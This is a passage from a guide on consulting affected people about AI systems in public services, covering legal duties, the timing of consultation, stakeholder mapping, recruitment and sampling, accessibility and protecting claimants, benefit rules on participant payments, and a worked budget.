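The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014. Haringey council in London had consulted residents on a plan to cut help for poor households, which would make many of them pay more council tax. It presented the cut as the unavoidable result of reduced government funding, without mentioning that it could have raised council tax, used its reserves or cut spending elsewhere. The Court found the consultation unlawful because fairness required the council to tell residents briefly about the alternatives it had rejected, which they could hardly be expected to know. For an AI system, such alternatives might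 include keeping the manual process or using the tool only to find people who are missing out on money.

Benefit claimants used the principles successfully in January 2025, when the High Court ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions over its consultation on changes to the test of whether people are fit for work. The department had not properly explained that many claimants would lose money or that saving money was a main reason for the changes, and it had allowed less than eight weeks for responses. The case concerned a policy rather than an algorithm, but the same reasoning would apply to a consultation that described a fraud model as a way to speed up payments.

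Even under these principles, an authority can consult fairly, consider every response and still do what most people opposed. The remedy may also come too late, as in Haringey, where the Court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order the council to repeat it.

### The duties compared

The table distinguishes a duty to assess a system from a duty to consult people about it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Is consultation required? | Who has a say | When | Must the organisation answer or publish? |
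|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from 2 December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | No, only an assessment | Nobody specified | Before first use | It must notify the regulator; public authorities also put a summary in an EU database |
| EU AI Act, recital 96 | Nobody | May | Representatives of affected groups, experts, civil society | During the assessment | No |
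| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Must, where appropriate | People whose data it processes, or their representatives | Before processing | It should record its reasons; it need not publish |
| HUDERIA (2024) | Nobody | Should | People who may be affected | Throughout the system's life | No |
| OECD guidance (2026) | Nobody; it addresses companies | Should | Affected people, above all the most vulnerable | Before major decisions, then continuously | It should respond to views and report how it deals with impacts |
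| Australia's policy and tool (2025) | Most federal agencies | Should; the assessment asks about it | Groups the system may significantly affect | Throughout the system's life | It records an answer internally |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Should; the assessment asks about it | Internal and external stakeholders | Before launch | It must publish the assessment results |
| US M-24-10 (replaced in April 2025) | Federal agencies | Must | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Design, development and use | It had to use the feedback in its decisions |
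| US M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | Must, where appropriate | End users and the public | Design, development and use | It should take account of feedback; it need not publish a reply |
| UK equality duty | Public authorities in Great Britain | No, but they must make enquiries | People with protected characteristics | Before and during the decision | It must be able to show due regard |
| Gunning principles | Public bodies that consult or have a duty to | Must be fair once it takes place | Those the body consults | At a formative stage | It must consider responses conscientiously |

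Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent is a separate and stronger claim than any of these.

### Buying a benefit-eligibility tool

Suppose a public agency buys a system that estimates whether applicants qualify for a benefit. A caseworker sees the estimate and makes the decision.

The AI Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use of AI, but the rules for such uses do not apply until December 2027. A Dutch city that starts using such a system in June 2027 therefore has no duty under Article 27 at that point, and it has until August 2030 to comply. If the city waits until January 2028, it must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment, submit the template and enter a summary in the EU database, but it does not have to speak to any claimants.

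On either date, the GDPR requires the city to seek applicants' views where appropriate. The city would struggle to argue that this is impractical, because the Participation Act already requires it to have arrangements for hearing from benefit recipients. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant can ask the city to explain what part the system played in the decision and can complain to the regulator about breaches of the Act. These rights, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended law, help applicants after a decision, when the system's design is already fixed.

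In England, the agency has a similar data protection duty, because the UK kept Article 35(9) after leaving the EU. It must also consider equality before it signs the contract. If the supplier will not reveal how the tool performs for disabled applicants, the Bridges ruling means that the agency cannot simply accept the refusal and go ahead. The agency has no automatic duty to consult the public, but if it does consult, it must do so before it has in effect chosen the tool, and it must explain what the tool does and which alternatives it considered.

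Applicants enforce these duties through judicial review, and they must act promptly, within three months at most. People who do not know that a tool exists may miss the deadline, and many of those scored by the Universal Credit advances model probably do not know about it.

In Canada, provinces run most social assistance, and the federal directive does not bind them. The directive would apply to a federal department that bought the tool for employment insurance. The department would complete the questionnaire, including the questions about consultation, and publish the results before launch. Depending on the system's impact level, it might also need an outside expert's review, and it would have to explain refusals to applicants and tell them how to challenge the decision. The published assessment would show whether the department had consulted external stakeholders. A blank or vague answer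 would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the launch.

The Dutch and English agencies have a qualified duty to ask, and the English agency's consultation must also pass a court's test of fairness. The Canadian department has the clearest duty to publish. None of the three has to obtain claimants' agreement.

### Where consultation is only encouraged

An organisation that is encouraged to consult people but doesn't do so breaks no rule, so those people have to complain about something else. Under the AI Act, they might argue that an assessment left out an affected group or a specific risk of harm, both of which Article 27 requires it to cover. If a city's assessment never mentioned applicants who share an address with relatives, and the tool kept rejecting them, the omission would be a reason to question the assessment. Consulting those applicants would have been the easiest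 way to avoid the problem. But this is hard to argue without seeing the full assessment, and the public will get only a summary.

Laws and guidance that only encourage consultation also let the organisation choose whom to ask and when. A team under commercial pressure will tend to choose people who are easy to reach and a date that does not delay the launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council was not consulted early, even though it had a standing role in law.

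Public bodies can commit to consulting more widely than the law requires, and nothing in Article 27 of the Act prevents this. In England, a clear public promise to consult can create a duty that courts will enforce. An agency can also write consultation into its contract with the supplier, so that it can demand changes to the tool afterwards without paying for each one. Legislators can go further and put the duty in law, as Oakland did with its ordinance on surveillance technology. Such a duty is harder to remove than one in a memorandum, as the replacement of M-24-10 suggests.

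People can complain about a company under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises even if the company has not broken the law. Governments that follow the guidelines run National Contact Points, where any person or organisation can bring a case. The contact point can offer mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations. A claimants' group could bring a case against the company that sold the eligibility tool, and a critical statement might worry the company's other customers. The contact point cannot order the company to consult anyone, and the procedure does not cover the agency that bought the tool.

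## Planning what is open to change and whom to hear

Most rules on AI let an organisation choose when it consults and whom it invites. A bad choice of either can make the consultation useless.

In the United States, for example, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays care workers to look after people at home. A 2016 federal law required states to verify each visit electronically, and states adopted phone apps that track workers' locations several times a day. Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gear Shift* that the developers apparently assumed all care takes place inside the home. If a worker takes a client grocery shopping, the app can flag the trip as an exception, which often delays or stops the worker's pay. Any care worker could have corrected this assumption. The law required states to consult care workers and families, but the states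 started too late for the consultation to influence the design.

Late timing was only part of the problem. Disability organisations and unions had warned federal and state agencies about the apps, but federal guidance to the states did not address their concerns. Federal law also required verification, so the states could not abandon it. An organisation planning a consultation therefore needs to know which decisions it can still make.

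### What consultation can still alter

Each decision in a project limits the ones that follow. The table lists the main decisions for an agency that wants a system to help assess benefit claims.

| Decision | What people can still change | What is usually fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | The agency can drop the idea, hire staff or simplify the claim form | Nothing, unless a law or a minister demands the system |
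| Purpose | Whether the tool looks for fraud, honest mistakes or people missing out on money | That there will be a tool |
| Data | Which records the tool uses | The purpose |
| Design | What the model predicts, which errors matter most, what caseworkers see | The purpose and, for a bought product, most of the model |
| Threshold | How many people the tool flags | The model and its data |
| Launch | The size of the trial, the letters, the human checks, the appeals | Nearly everything about the model |
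| Withdrawal | What would make the agency switch the tool off or let the contract lapse | The money already spent |

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many US state leaders start planning how to introduce AI before deciding whether it is appropriate.

When an agency buys a system, most of these decisions become hard to reopen well before it signs a contract. The agency starts with a goal, turns it into a list of functions, and publishes a request for proposals, the document that invites suppliers to bid. Young and colleagues argue that even the drafting of this document is too late for public input to have its full effect. San Diego turned the goal of public safety into a network of cameras on light poles, and had installed hundreds of them before activists objected. The city rolled the programme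 back in 2020 after a public backlash, but restarted it in 2024 with added licence plate readers.

San José, also in California, consulted residents while it was still choosing what to test in a project to make its roads safer with object detection, software that recognises things in images. City staff worked with Young's team to hold sessions with groups such systems might harm, including immigrants and people experiencing homelessness. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government agencies, reports that privacy concerns led the city to drop the detection of homeless encampments and graffiti. The city first tested the software on potholes and rubbish instead. Young helped with the consultation and so is not a neutral source, but removing two named uses from a trial is a concrete change.

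After signing a contract, an agency can still decide which claims go through the tool, what staff do with the result and how people appeal. It may also be able to set the threshold and turn features off. Changes to the model depend on the supplier, who may charge for them or refuse. An agency that consults at this stage should tell people that the model is not up for discussion. It is better to consult earlier and write the answers into the bidding requirements. One programme in Long Beach, California, goes further by having residents define the problem, call for proposals, evaluate the bids and choose the supplier.

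Some systems never go through a formal purchase, because staff may sign up for a free trial or a company may donate its software for a pilot. Such trials often avoid the usual checks and can continue indefinitely. Young and colleagues report that community organisations see them as the most likely way for high-risk technology to arrive. Before a pilot starts, an agency should therefore consult the community and agree an end date and the results that would lead it to stop the pilot.

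The GovAI Coalition estimates that local governments typically need two to six months for one engagement initiative. That includes one to three months to prepare, two to four weeks to publicise the events, up to a month to report back, and a month or two to work the responses into decisions. An agency that wants to invite bids in September should probably start in March. The coalition also suggests telling managers that early engagement does not delay a project, but this is a talking point rather than a finding, and six months is a real delay for a team that has not planned for it.

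Some activists object to consultation itself. At the workshop that led to *Gear Shift*, activists warned of participation washing, in which asking for input gives officials a "permission structure" for buying what they wanted anyway. Young and her co-authors leave the disagreement open, though they accept that consultation may be inappropriate for a technology that is harmful however an agency uses it. An agency can partly answer the objection by letting participants discuss whether to reject the system and naming the person who could make that decision. If nothing can change, the agency should inform people rather than take up their time with a consultation.

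### How companies involve people in practice

Commercial developers tend to involve people late, and to involve mostly users. Kallina and colleagues compared this practice with the aims of 56 official guidance documents from eleven multi-stakeholder bodies, eight intergovernmental bodies, six governmental bodies and four civil society groups. They left out companies' own guidance because they wanted to compare commercial practice with outside expectations.

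The documents linked stakeholder involvement to five benefits:

| Hoped-for benefit | Organisations, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Shifting decision-making power towards affected people | 26 |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 |
| Anticipating risks better | 22 |
| Increasing public understanding and trust | 16 |
| Letting the public scrutinise and monitor systems | 15 |

Only 11% of the 130 practitioners in the survey wanted to give affected people some control, and only 14% wanted to increase public trust. Their most common aims were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%).

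Their choice of participants reflected these aims. Most (58%) had involved typical end users. Only 4% had involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it, and 11% had involved people affected by the system who do not use it, though 32% said there were such people.

These percentages cover all 130 practitioners. Kallina and colleagues separately analysed whether teams that expected to affect a group were more likely to involve it. Their percentages work out to three of the 37 practitioners who expected an effect on the public having involved it, compared with two of the other 93. For affected non-users, the figures were six of the 42 who expected an effect and eight of the other 88. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that whether a system affected a group made no difference to whether teams involved it. With such small numbers,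 the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The more reliable finding is that over nine in ten of the teams that expected to affect the public had not involved it.

The most common methods were testing a prototype (42%) and testing usability (41%). Once there is a prototype to test, a tester can point out a confusing screen but can rarely question the system's purpose. Eight of the ten practitioners interviewed said that most outside involvement came late. None of them had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other affected people. Managers, or a client's managers, usually set the objective, and only three interviewees had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

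The interviews also suggest why. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between what stakeholders might say and their company's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". An unwelcome answer about a screen layout is much less disruptive than one about the product's purpose.

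The survey does not represent AI practitioners in general. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a paid panel of research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. Most were men (82%) and lived in Europe (84%), and a quarter had less than a year's experience of AI work. About two-thirds of the systems were for an organisation's internal use, where effects on the public may be remote. The ten interviewees volunteered from among the survey respondents, and nine were men. Because the recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, it probably attracted people interested in the subject. The researchers suspect that practice elsewhere is even weaker, which seems plausible.

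Public agencies have their own reasons to delay consultation. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) reports on interviews with eight people who had worked on public participation in or with UK central government. Most described a culture in which civil servants feared opening their work to public and media scrutiny. They also said senior leaders need to set aside money and time for engagement. Eight interviews are too few to show how widespread this fear is, but it would lead officials to consult only once a plan is safe to announce.

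### Matching the effort to the risk

No organisation can consult for months about every piece of software. To decide how much consultation a project needs, the Alan Turing Institute advises teams to consider the risk of harm, the gaps in their own background and knowledge, and what the project needs to learn. For a tool that transcribes an agency's internal meetings, talking to the staff who attend them may be enough. A tool that can delay someone's rent money needs early and repeated consultation with several groups, especially if nobody on the team has ever claimed benefits.

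Budgets, deadlines and the difficulty of reaching isolated people may force a team to do less than its own assessment recommends. The institute advises teams to write down the reasons for the compromise. A reviewer can then see whether the team cut back because the risk was low or because the launch date was close.

This approach is circular in that the team has to estimate the risk before it decides how much to consult, but it consults partly because it may have overlooked risks. For example, a team that thinks care happens only at home will rate a location-tracking app as fairly harmless.

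A quick first round of enquiries can help the team find out how much consultation a project needs. Oscar Romero of New York's Civic Engagement Commission told the workshop behind *Gear Shift* that even a phone call is better than nothing, because people with direct experience often spot a problem quickly. Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that communities have already documented many of their concerns, and said officials should read that material before asking again. A few calls and a day of reading could be enough to change a project's rating from low risk to high. The team should not record these enquiries as the consultation itself.

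### Mapping who is affected

*Stakeholder mapping* means listing the people with an interest in a system and working out how it affects them and how much influence they have. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025) sets out a workshop procedure for teams that the UK Ministry of Justice helped to develop. An agency could use it for a benefit-eligibility tool, for example.

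The team first describes the tool, where staff will use it and the data it relies on, drawing on the business case, discussions and desk research. It then lists the effects the tool might have on people and their rights. The team should date and keep this list so that it can recognise unforeseen impacts later.

Next, the team lists the groups involved. It asks who already takes an interest in the tool, whom it is most likely to affect, who most needs its benefits, whose rights are at stake, and who has the most and least power. The GovAI Coalition adds questions about history, such as whom earlier projects affected but overlooked, and what has happened to relationships with past participants. It also recommends attending public events to see which organisations are already active.

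The coalition calls people who use a system *direct* stakeholders, and people who are affected without using it *indirect* stakeholders. For the eligibility tool, the caseworker is a direct stakeholder and the applicant an indirect one, although the applicant has far more to lose.

A map that starts from the finished tool is also likely to miss people who helped make it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* defines its subject as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. It draws on interviews with three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. One woman had worked as a paid content moderator without realising that she was training an AI system, and had to watch violent videos of a war in her home country. A volunteer moderator said she could either leave her online community or accept the use of its data for AI. Twelve interviews cannot show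 how common such experiences are, but they give a buyer good reason to ask who labelled the supplier's data and under what conditions.

The booklet has questions about impact and power but no scoring scale, so a team can use a simple one. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| Group | Exposure to harm | Power over the project | How the agency might hear from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with irregular pay | High | Low | Directly, before it chooses a tool |
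| Relatives who lend money when a payment is late | Medium | Low | Through applicants |
| Caseworkers | Medium | Medium | Through staff sessions and their union |
| Advice charities | Low | Medium | In meetings about the cases they see |
| People who labelled the training data | Unknown | Low | Through the supplier, then directly if possible |
| The supplier | Low | High | In contract talks |

When using this chart to find harms, the agency should start with groups that have high exposure and little power, since they are the least likely to be heard otherwise. Managers often use such charts for a different purpose, to decide which powerful people they need to keep happy. An "unknown" rating is also useful, because it shows the team what to find out next.

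The team then examines its own *positionality*, meaning how its members' backgrounds and jobs affect what they notice. They consider their education, class, personal characteristics and place in the organisation, and compare these with the lives of affected people. Nobody has to disclose anything they would rather keep private. They may find that no one on the team has had an irregular income, but they cannot learn from this exercise what that is like. A colleague who has claimed benefits may spot some mistakes, but she also depends on the agency for her salary and cannot stand in for claimants generally.

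Finally, the team writes down why it is engaging each group and how that group can influence the result. The Alan Turing Institute describes four degrees of participation (inform, consult, partner and empower), which roughly match informing, consultation, partnership and the top two rungs on Arnstein's ladder. It suggests methods for each degree and lists focus groups under partnership, which can mislead a team. If the agency sets the questions and makes the decision, a focus group is still consultation. The plan should therefore name both the method and the person who will make each decision.

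### Who can speak for a group

Affected people can describe what happened to them in detail that nobody else has. An applicant may know that her employer reports wages on a date that makes her income look higher than it is. But she speaks only for herself, and people who volunteer for a consultation may have more time, confidence or anger than those who don't.

A membership body can gather many such accounts and keep up the pressure after a meeting ends. If its members elect its leaders, they can also replace them. Young and colleagues argue that states should have treated unions such as the Service Employees International Union as a primary authority on the home care apps. But a union of care workers does not speak for the clients, who might want some record of whether a worker arrived. Young and colleagues also warn that people may not accept an organisation's claim to represent them. An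 agency can ask the organisation how many members it has, how they choose their leaders and when it last consulted them about the issue.

Proxy representatives, such as caseworkers and charity staff, see many cases and can speak when taking part directly would be dangerous or exhausting for those affected. They know less about people who never ask for help, and a charity that depends on the agency for funding may hesitate to criticise it. Proxies can add to what affected people say but should not replace them. An authority risks replacing them when it counts service providers as "community", as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has done. Amsterdam's Participation Council included both claimants and proxies, so its membership list alone would not show whose experience a particular objection was based on.

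A random sample, by contrast, can show how the wider public would weigh a trade-off, such as saving money against investigating innocent people, without relying on whoever turns up. New York's participatory budgeting programme selects 100 to 120 residents by lot for its five borough assemblies, balancing them by age, gender, race and education. They deliberate for 16 hours over six meetings and draw up the projects for a public vote. But the lottery draws only on people who have applied, so it misses people who never would. Most members of a random group will also know nothing about claiming a particular benefit.

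### How projects find their participants

Many projects recruit whoever they can reach. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 participatory AI projects and found that 24 had involved people who would use a system's decisions, but only 14 had involved people subject to those decisions. Researchers initiated recruitment in 24 projects and participants in five. Projects most often recruited through organisations (22 projects), followed by websites, social media and other channels (17), personal networks (10) and events (6). Some used more than one route.

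Organisations can provide trust and contacts that a project team lacks, but they also decide whom the team meets. The five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed all relied heavily on personal networks. One tried to avoid this by contacting strangers, because staying "too close to home" meant hearing from the same people with the same interests. Cold calls had mixed results. Another interviewee recalled a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits but started no collaborations. People may not reply because they are busy, or because they distrust an institution that has treated their community badly before.

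Some projects leave people out because including them is difficult. One interviewee regretted leaving out a group whose involvement might have added years of approvals and other logistics, and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Such a sample can help reveal a problem, but it isn't useful for estimating how many people have it.

Only 17 of the 37 projects Kim and colleagues chose documented how they had recruited every group involved. These counts do not measure the whole field, because Kim and colleagues selected projects to show a variety of methods and interviewed researchers they already knew of. Their advice to record refusals and failed approaches as well as successes is still sound, because a list of participants cannot show, for example, that an agency invited ten disability groups and nine declined. Some of those nine might accept if the agency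 offered payment and accessible meetings.

### Why a random group misses small minorities

A random sample can miss a small group that the tool may harm. If the group makes up 2% of a large population and an agency picks 30 people at random, the chance that it picks nobody from the group is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

For a 95% chance of including at least one member, the agency needs enough people, *n*, for 0.98ⁿ to be 0.05 or less. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.98 gives about 148.3, so it needs 149 people. The same calculation works for groups of other sizes.

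| Group's share of the population | Chance that 30 random people include no member | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |

These figures apply if everyone accepts the invitation. If members of the 2% group accept half as often as other people, they make up about 1% of those who come. The chance of missing them in a group of 30 then rises to about 74%, and the agency needs 296 participants instead of 149.

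A meeting of 149 people is expensive and leaves little time for each of them. It is much easier to over-recruit, which means giving a small group a larger share of the places than its share of the population. The agency could reserve six of the 30 places for the 2% group, ten times its proportional share.

The drawback is that a show of hands in that room is no longer an estimate of public opinion. To correct for this, the agency would have to count each of the six members as a tenth of a person, so all six together would count for less than one participant. That weighting suits an opinion poll but not a search for harms, where one credible account of a missed payment is enough reason to investigate.

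Reserving a single place for the group would not be enough. Suppose the tool causes a particular problem for one in five members of the group. One member chosen at random has a 20% chance of having experienced it. With six members, the chance that at least one has is 74%, and it takes 14 to reach 95%. A random sample of the whole population would need about 700 people to include 14 members on average.

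A lone member also has to explain a whole group to 29 strangers, with no other member there to confirm or correct what she says. If she uses a wheelchair, she may know little about how the tool treats someone with a mental illness, though the agency's form lists them both as "disabled". However many members attend, nobody has authorised them to agree to anything for the group. To get the group's agreement, the agency has to negotiate with a body that the group can hold to account. If it has spoken to three wheelchair users, it should report that rather than claim it consulted disabled people.

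## Making it possible and safe for marginalised people to take part

An agency can invite the right people and still not hear from them. Some cannot pay the fare or leave a disabled parent for an afternoon. Others come but keep their criticism to themselves, because the agency's decisions affect whether they can pay the rent. Money and planning solve most of the practical problems, but fear of the agency is harder to remove.

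### Practical barriers

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, has written guidance on engagement for commercial developers. Most of it suits public bodies too. Its *Summary Guidance and Cautions* lists mistaken assumptions, including that all participants speak English, have stable internet access, and will feel comfortable asking for what they need. An agency that waits for requests will mostly hear from confident people, so it is better to list the available help on the invitation and let people tick what they want.

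British organisations publish enough prices for an organiser to estimate the cost of much of this help. The Medical Research Council's *Guidance on payment for public partners* gives the hourly fee that this public funder pays members of the public, which is equivalent to what it pays its own committee members. NUBSLI's *Freelance fees* (2026) reports the median charges of British Sign Language interpreters, and Royal Greenwich, a London borough, lists prices for spoken-language interpreting and translation. Disability Equality Scotland's *Easy Read Service Pricing Policy* (2026) gives prices for Easy Read, a format that combines short sentences with pictures. A university's *Rewards recognition policy* supports paying at least £100 an hour to community groups that put an organiser in touch with their members.

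| Barrier | What helps | Typical cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of attending | A fee, with travel booked or expenses paid in advance | £27.50 an hour, plus fares | People accept and then drop out on the day |
| Work and caring | Evening sessions, paid childcare or a replacement carer | Local care rates | Most of those who come are retired or attending as part of their job |
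| Difficulty reading | An Easy Read version that people who use Easy Read have checked | £377 for up to 1,000 words; £150 an hour for the check | Supporters answer for participants |
| Deafness | Two sign language interpreters for any session over an hour | About £380 per half day in London | The discussion moves on before deaf participants can reply |
| Little English | A professional interpreter and a translated briefing | £90 for two hours; 12.5p a word plus £21.50 | Long answers come back as one sentence |
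| Poor internet access | Meetings in person or by phone, or money for data | £5 for data per online meeting | People lose their connection and nobody rings them |
| Fear of the agency | An independent facilitator who keeps the names | The facilitator's fee | All the comments are polite and concern small details |
| Painful experiences | Questions in advance, freedom to skip them, support afterwards | A counsellor's time | People do not return after the first session |
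| Past bad treatment | An honest account of what happened last time, and help from a group people trust | At least £100 an hour for the group | Groups decline without giving a reason |

Late planning wastes much of this money. Disability Equality Scotland needs two to three weeks to produce a short Easy Read document, and it charges 30% more for consultations and surveys because their layout is complicated. Sign language interpreters typically charge the full fee if the organiser cancels within a week of the booked date. If the hearing participants get the briefing a month ahead and the Easy Read version arrives two days before the meeting, the agency has met the format requirement but hasn't given everyone the same chance to prepare.

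AI tools may reduce some of these costs. In *Easy Read*, My Life My Choice, a group that offers document checks by people with learning disabilities, recommends a tool that turns documents into Easy Read. It also tells users to check the result for accuracy. This check is especially important for a consultation document, because a mistake in simplifying a question changes what people are answering.

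Past bad treatment takes longer to overcome than other barriers to taking part. CSIRO's *Operationalise inclusive and substantive community engagement* (2023), from Australia's national science agency, suggests appointing a community engagement manager who works with the affected communities during development and for a fixed period after launch. Where those communities are diverse, it says a team drawn from minority groups is preferable. This gives people someone to contact when a promise isn't kept. But a manager is not independent of the agency that employs them, which matters when people are afraid.

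### Criticising the body that controls your income

Partnership on AI warns that engagement can be unintentionally coercive because participants feel they have to support the company's suggestions. Customers who feel this way can usually buy from someone else, but benefit claimants, visa applicants and prisoners have no other agency to go to.

A letter from a benefits department asking someone to "attend a session" looks a lot like a summons, even if the small print says it is voluntary. An independent organisation should therefore send the invitations and tell people that it will not report who refused.

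People also have reason to worry about what they reveal. A claimant might explain that a late payment did not leave her hungry because her brother lent her money, or that she managed a long journey on a good day. Both remarks help the project team understand the system's effects, but a fraud investigator might treat the loan as undeclared income, and a disability assessor might treat the journey as evidence that she is less disabled than she claimed.

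Several arrangements reduce this risk:

- The facilitator keeps the attendance list and gives the agency only themes and quotations that participants have approved. In a group of 24, removing names is not enough, because a detail such as an unusual job can identify someone.
- Agency staff explain the system, answer questions and leave before the discussion starts.
- A senior official promises in writing that nothing said in the sessions will go into case files or to fraud teams. The facilitator explains any exceptions at the beginning, such as a duty to act if someone is in serious danger.
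- Participants get a contact outside the agency whom they can tell about any review or sanction that follows.

An agency that cannot lawfully promise to keep material from the sessions out of its case files should say so before anyone speaks, so that people can choose to take part through an advice charity instead. Even with a promise, retaliation is hard to prove. A benefit review three weeks after a session may be a coincidence, and a group of 24 people is too small for a comparison of review rates to show whether it was. The outside contact therefore needs authority to ask why each review began.

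The agency pays the facilitator, so the contract has to protect the facilitator's independence. The agency should not be able to edit the report or prevent its publication. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* also asks organisers whether people can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and whether a policy protects those who publicly expose problems. A supplier that has trade secrets to protect can leave them out of the sessions, since claimants rarely need the source code to explain how a delay affects them. A non-disclosure agreement might stop claimants from asking a welfare adviser about what they have heard.

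Participants should be able to leave at any point, keep the fee for the session and withdraw what they have said. Partnership on AI asks whether they can still withdraw after the engagement ends. Late withdrawal conflicts with anonymity, because a facilitator who has destroyed the list linking names to comments can't find the comments to remove. A practical compromise is to keep the list until participants have checked the draft report, tell them the date it will be destroyed, and accept withdrawals until then. Participants probably can't use their right to withdraw if the form mentions it but gives no name or phone number to contact.

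*Trauma-aware* practice means planning sessions on the assumption that some participants have been through something terrible, without making them prove it. Facilitators can ask what the system should do when a payment is late and let participants decide whether to describe their own experience. Partnership on AI suggests having mental health professionals available for follow-up. Organisers can also provide a quiet room and hourly breaks at almost no cost.

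### Paying people without cutting their benefits

Paying participants is fair and brings in people who could not otherwise come, but it can also reduce the income of the people the agency most wants to hear from.

Universal Credit falls by 55p for every £1 of earnings, according to the government's guide *Universal Credit*. People who are responsible for a child, or whose disability or health condition limits their ability to work, have a *work allowance*, an amount they can earn each month before the benefit starts to fall. It is £427 if they get help with housing costs and £710 otherwise. Suppose a participant receives £82.50 for a two-hour session and an hour's preparation. If she has no work allowance, she loses about £45 of benefit and keeps £37, or roughly £12 an hour. If she has an allowance and no other earnings, she keeps the full £82.50.

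Vouchers might avoid the loss, but official and expert advice conflict. According to the Scottish Government's *Research*, DWP told the government that cash payments count as earnings but vouchers do not affect Universal Credit. The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a British charity, has advised that payment for someone's time always counts as earnings, even in vouchers. DWP's statement deserves more weight for Universal Credit because the department applies the rules and was referring specifically to non-cash vouchers. Even so, participants should not have to argue the point with a job centre alone.

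The Scottish Government objects to the voucher rule for a different reason, arguing that paying claimants in vouchers while others choose how they are paid suggests that officials do not trust claimants. It has asked DWP to change its position, so far without success. For now, the best an organiser can do is explain the consequences and offer everyone the same choice.

A fee can also lead to a mistaken decision about someone's benefits. SCIE's *Paying people who receive benefits* (2021) describes staff taking involvement as evidence that someone is fit for work or needs less care, or counting repaid expenses as income. If an organisation puts participants on its payroll, the job centre may take the request for a tax code as a sign of a new job and stop their benefits. The remedy is a letter on the organisation's headed paper containing the phrase "service user involvement", because benefit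 rules treat such involvement differently from work. Learning for Involvement's *Liaison with Jobcentre Plus* offers a template. Under the rules for service user involvement, neither repaid expenses nor a fee that the person declines count as earnings.

SCIE's account of the rules covers public services and bodies such as universities and charities that do research or planning to improve those services. Software companies are less clearly covered, so a supplier running its own consultation should check before promising anyone that the rules apply.

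SCIE advises that people on Universal Credit can start taking part at any time and report the payment afterwards, while those on Employment and Support Allowance must send in a form before they earn anything. SCIE last updated its figures in 2023, so organisers should not rely on its earnings limits. LocalMotion's *Participation Support Guidance* (2026) recommends referring people to a welfare adviser, since most organisers are not qualified to advise them.

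Since 30 April 2026, work or volunteering cannot on its own lead to a reassessment of certain disability and incapacity benefits. But according to *Right to Try* (2026), officials may still reassess someone if their abilities have clearly improved or fraud is suspected, and the rule does not cover people waiting for their first incapacity assessment. Organisers would therefore be wrong to tell participants that taking part is now completely safe. The government's advisory committee thought the regulations might not reassure claimants enough, according to the official reply in *The Universal Credit, Personal Independence Payment and Employment and Support Allowance (Amendment)*.

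### A budget for 24 people and three sessions

Suppose an agency in London consults 24 people about a benefit-eligibility tool, in three two-hour sessions in person. One participant uses sign language and another needs a spoken-language interpreter. The agency pays each participant for an hour of preparation per session. NIHR ARC EoE, a health research group in the east of England, also pays for preparation, at £110 for a two-hour meeting with two hours' reading.

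| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' fees | 24 people × 3 sessions × 3 hours × £27.50 | £5,940.00 |
| Sign language interpreters | 2 interpreters × 3 half days × £190 | £1,140.00 |
| Spoken-language interpreter | 3 sessions × (£90 + £5.25 travel) | £285.75 |
| Translated briefing | 1,000 words × 12.5p + £21.50 | £146.50 |
| Easy Read briefing and user check | £377 + 2 hours × £150 | £677.00 |
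| Community group's help | 10 hours × £100 | £1,000.00 |
| Independent facilitators | 10 days × £500 (assumed) | £5,000.00 |
| Participants' travel | 72 journeys there and back × £10 (assumed) | £720.00 |
| Childcare, replacement carers and support workers | 78 hours × £15 (assumed) | £1,170.00 |
| Welfare adviser | 2 days × £300 (assumed) | £600.00 |
| Counsellor on hand | 3 half days × £150 (assumed) | £450.00 |
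| Room and food | 3 sessions × £250 (assumed) | £750.00 |
| **Total** | | **£17,879.25** |

With a 10% contingency, the agency needs about £19,700, or £820 per participant, excluding any VAT and its own staff's time. Participants' fees make up a third of the total. A budget that covers only vouchers and food for the 24 participants leaves out most of what makes the sessions accessible and safe.

The fees could reasonably be higher. The *Participation Payments Policy* (2026) of NSUN, a British mental health network, sets £100 for a focus group, which would bring the fees to £7,200. The Health Research Authority (HRA) reported that the health research funder NIHR raised its own rates by 10% in December 2025. But if all 24 participants were paid in cash and received Universal Credit with no work allowance, their benefits would fall by £3,267 in total, more than half of what the agency had paid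 them. The £600 for a welfare adviser is there so that participants know about this beforehand.

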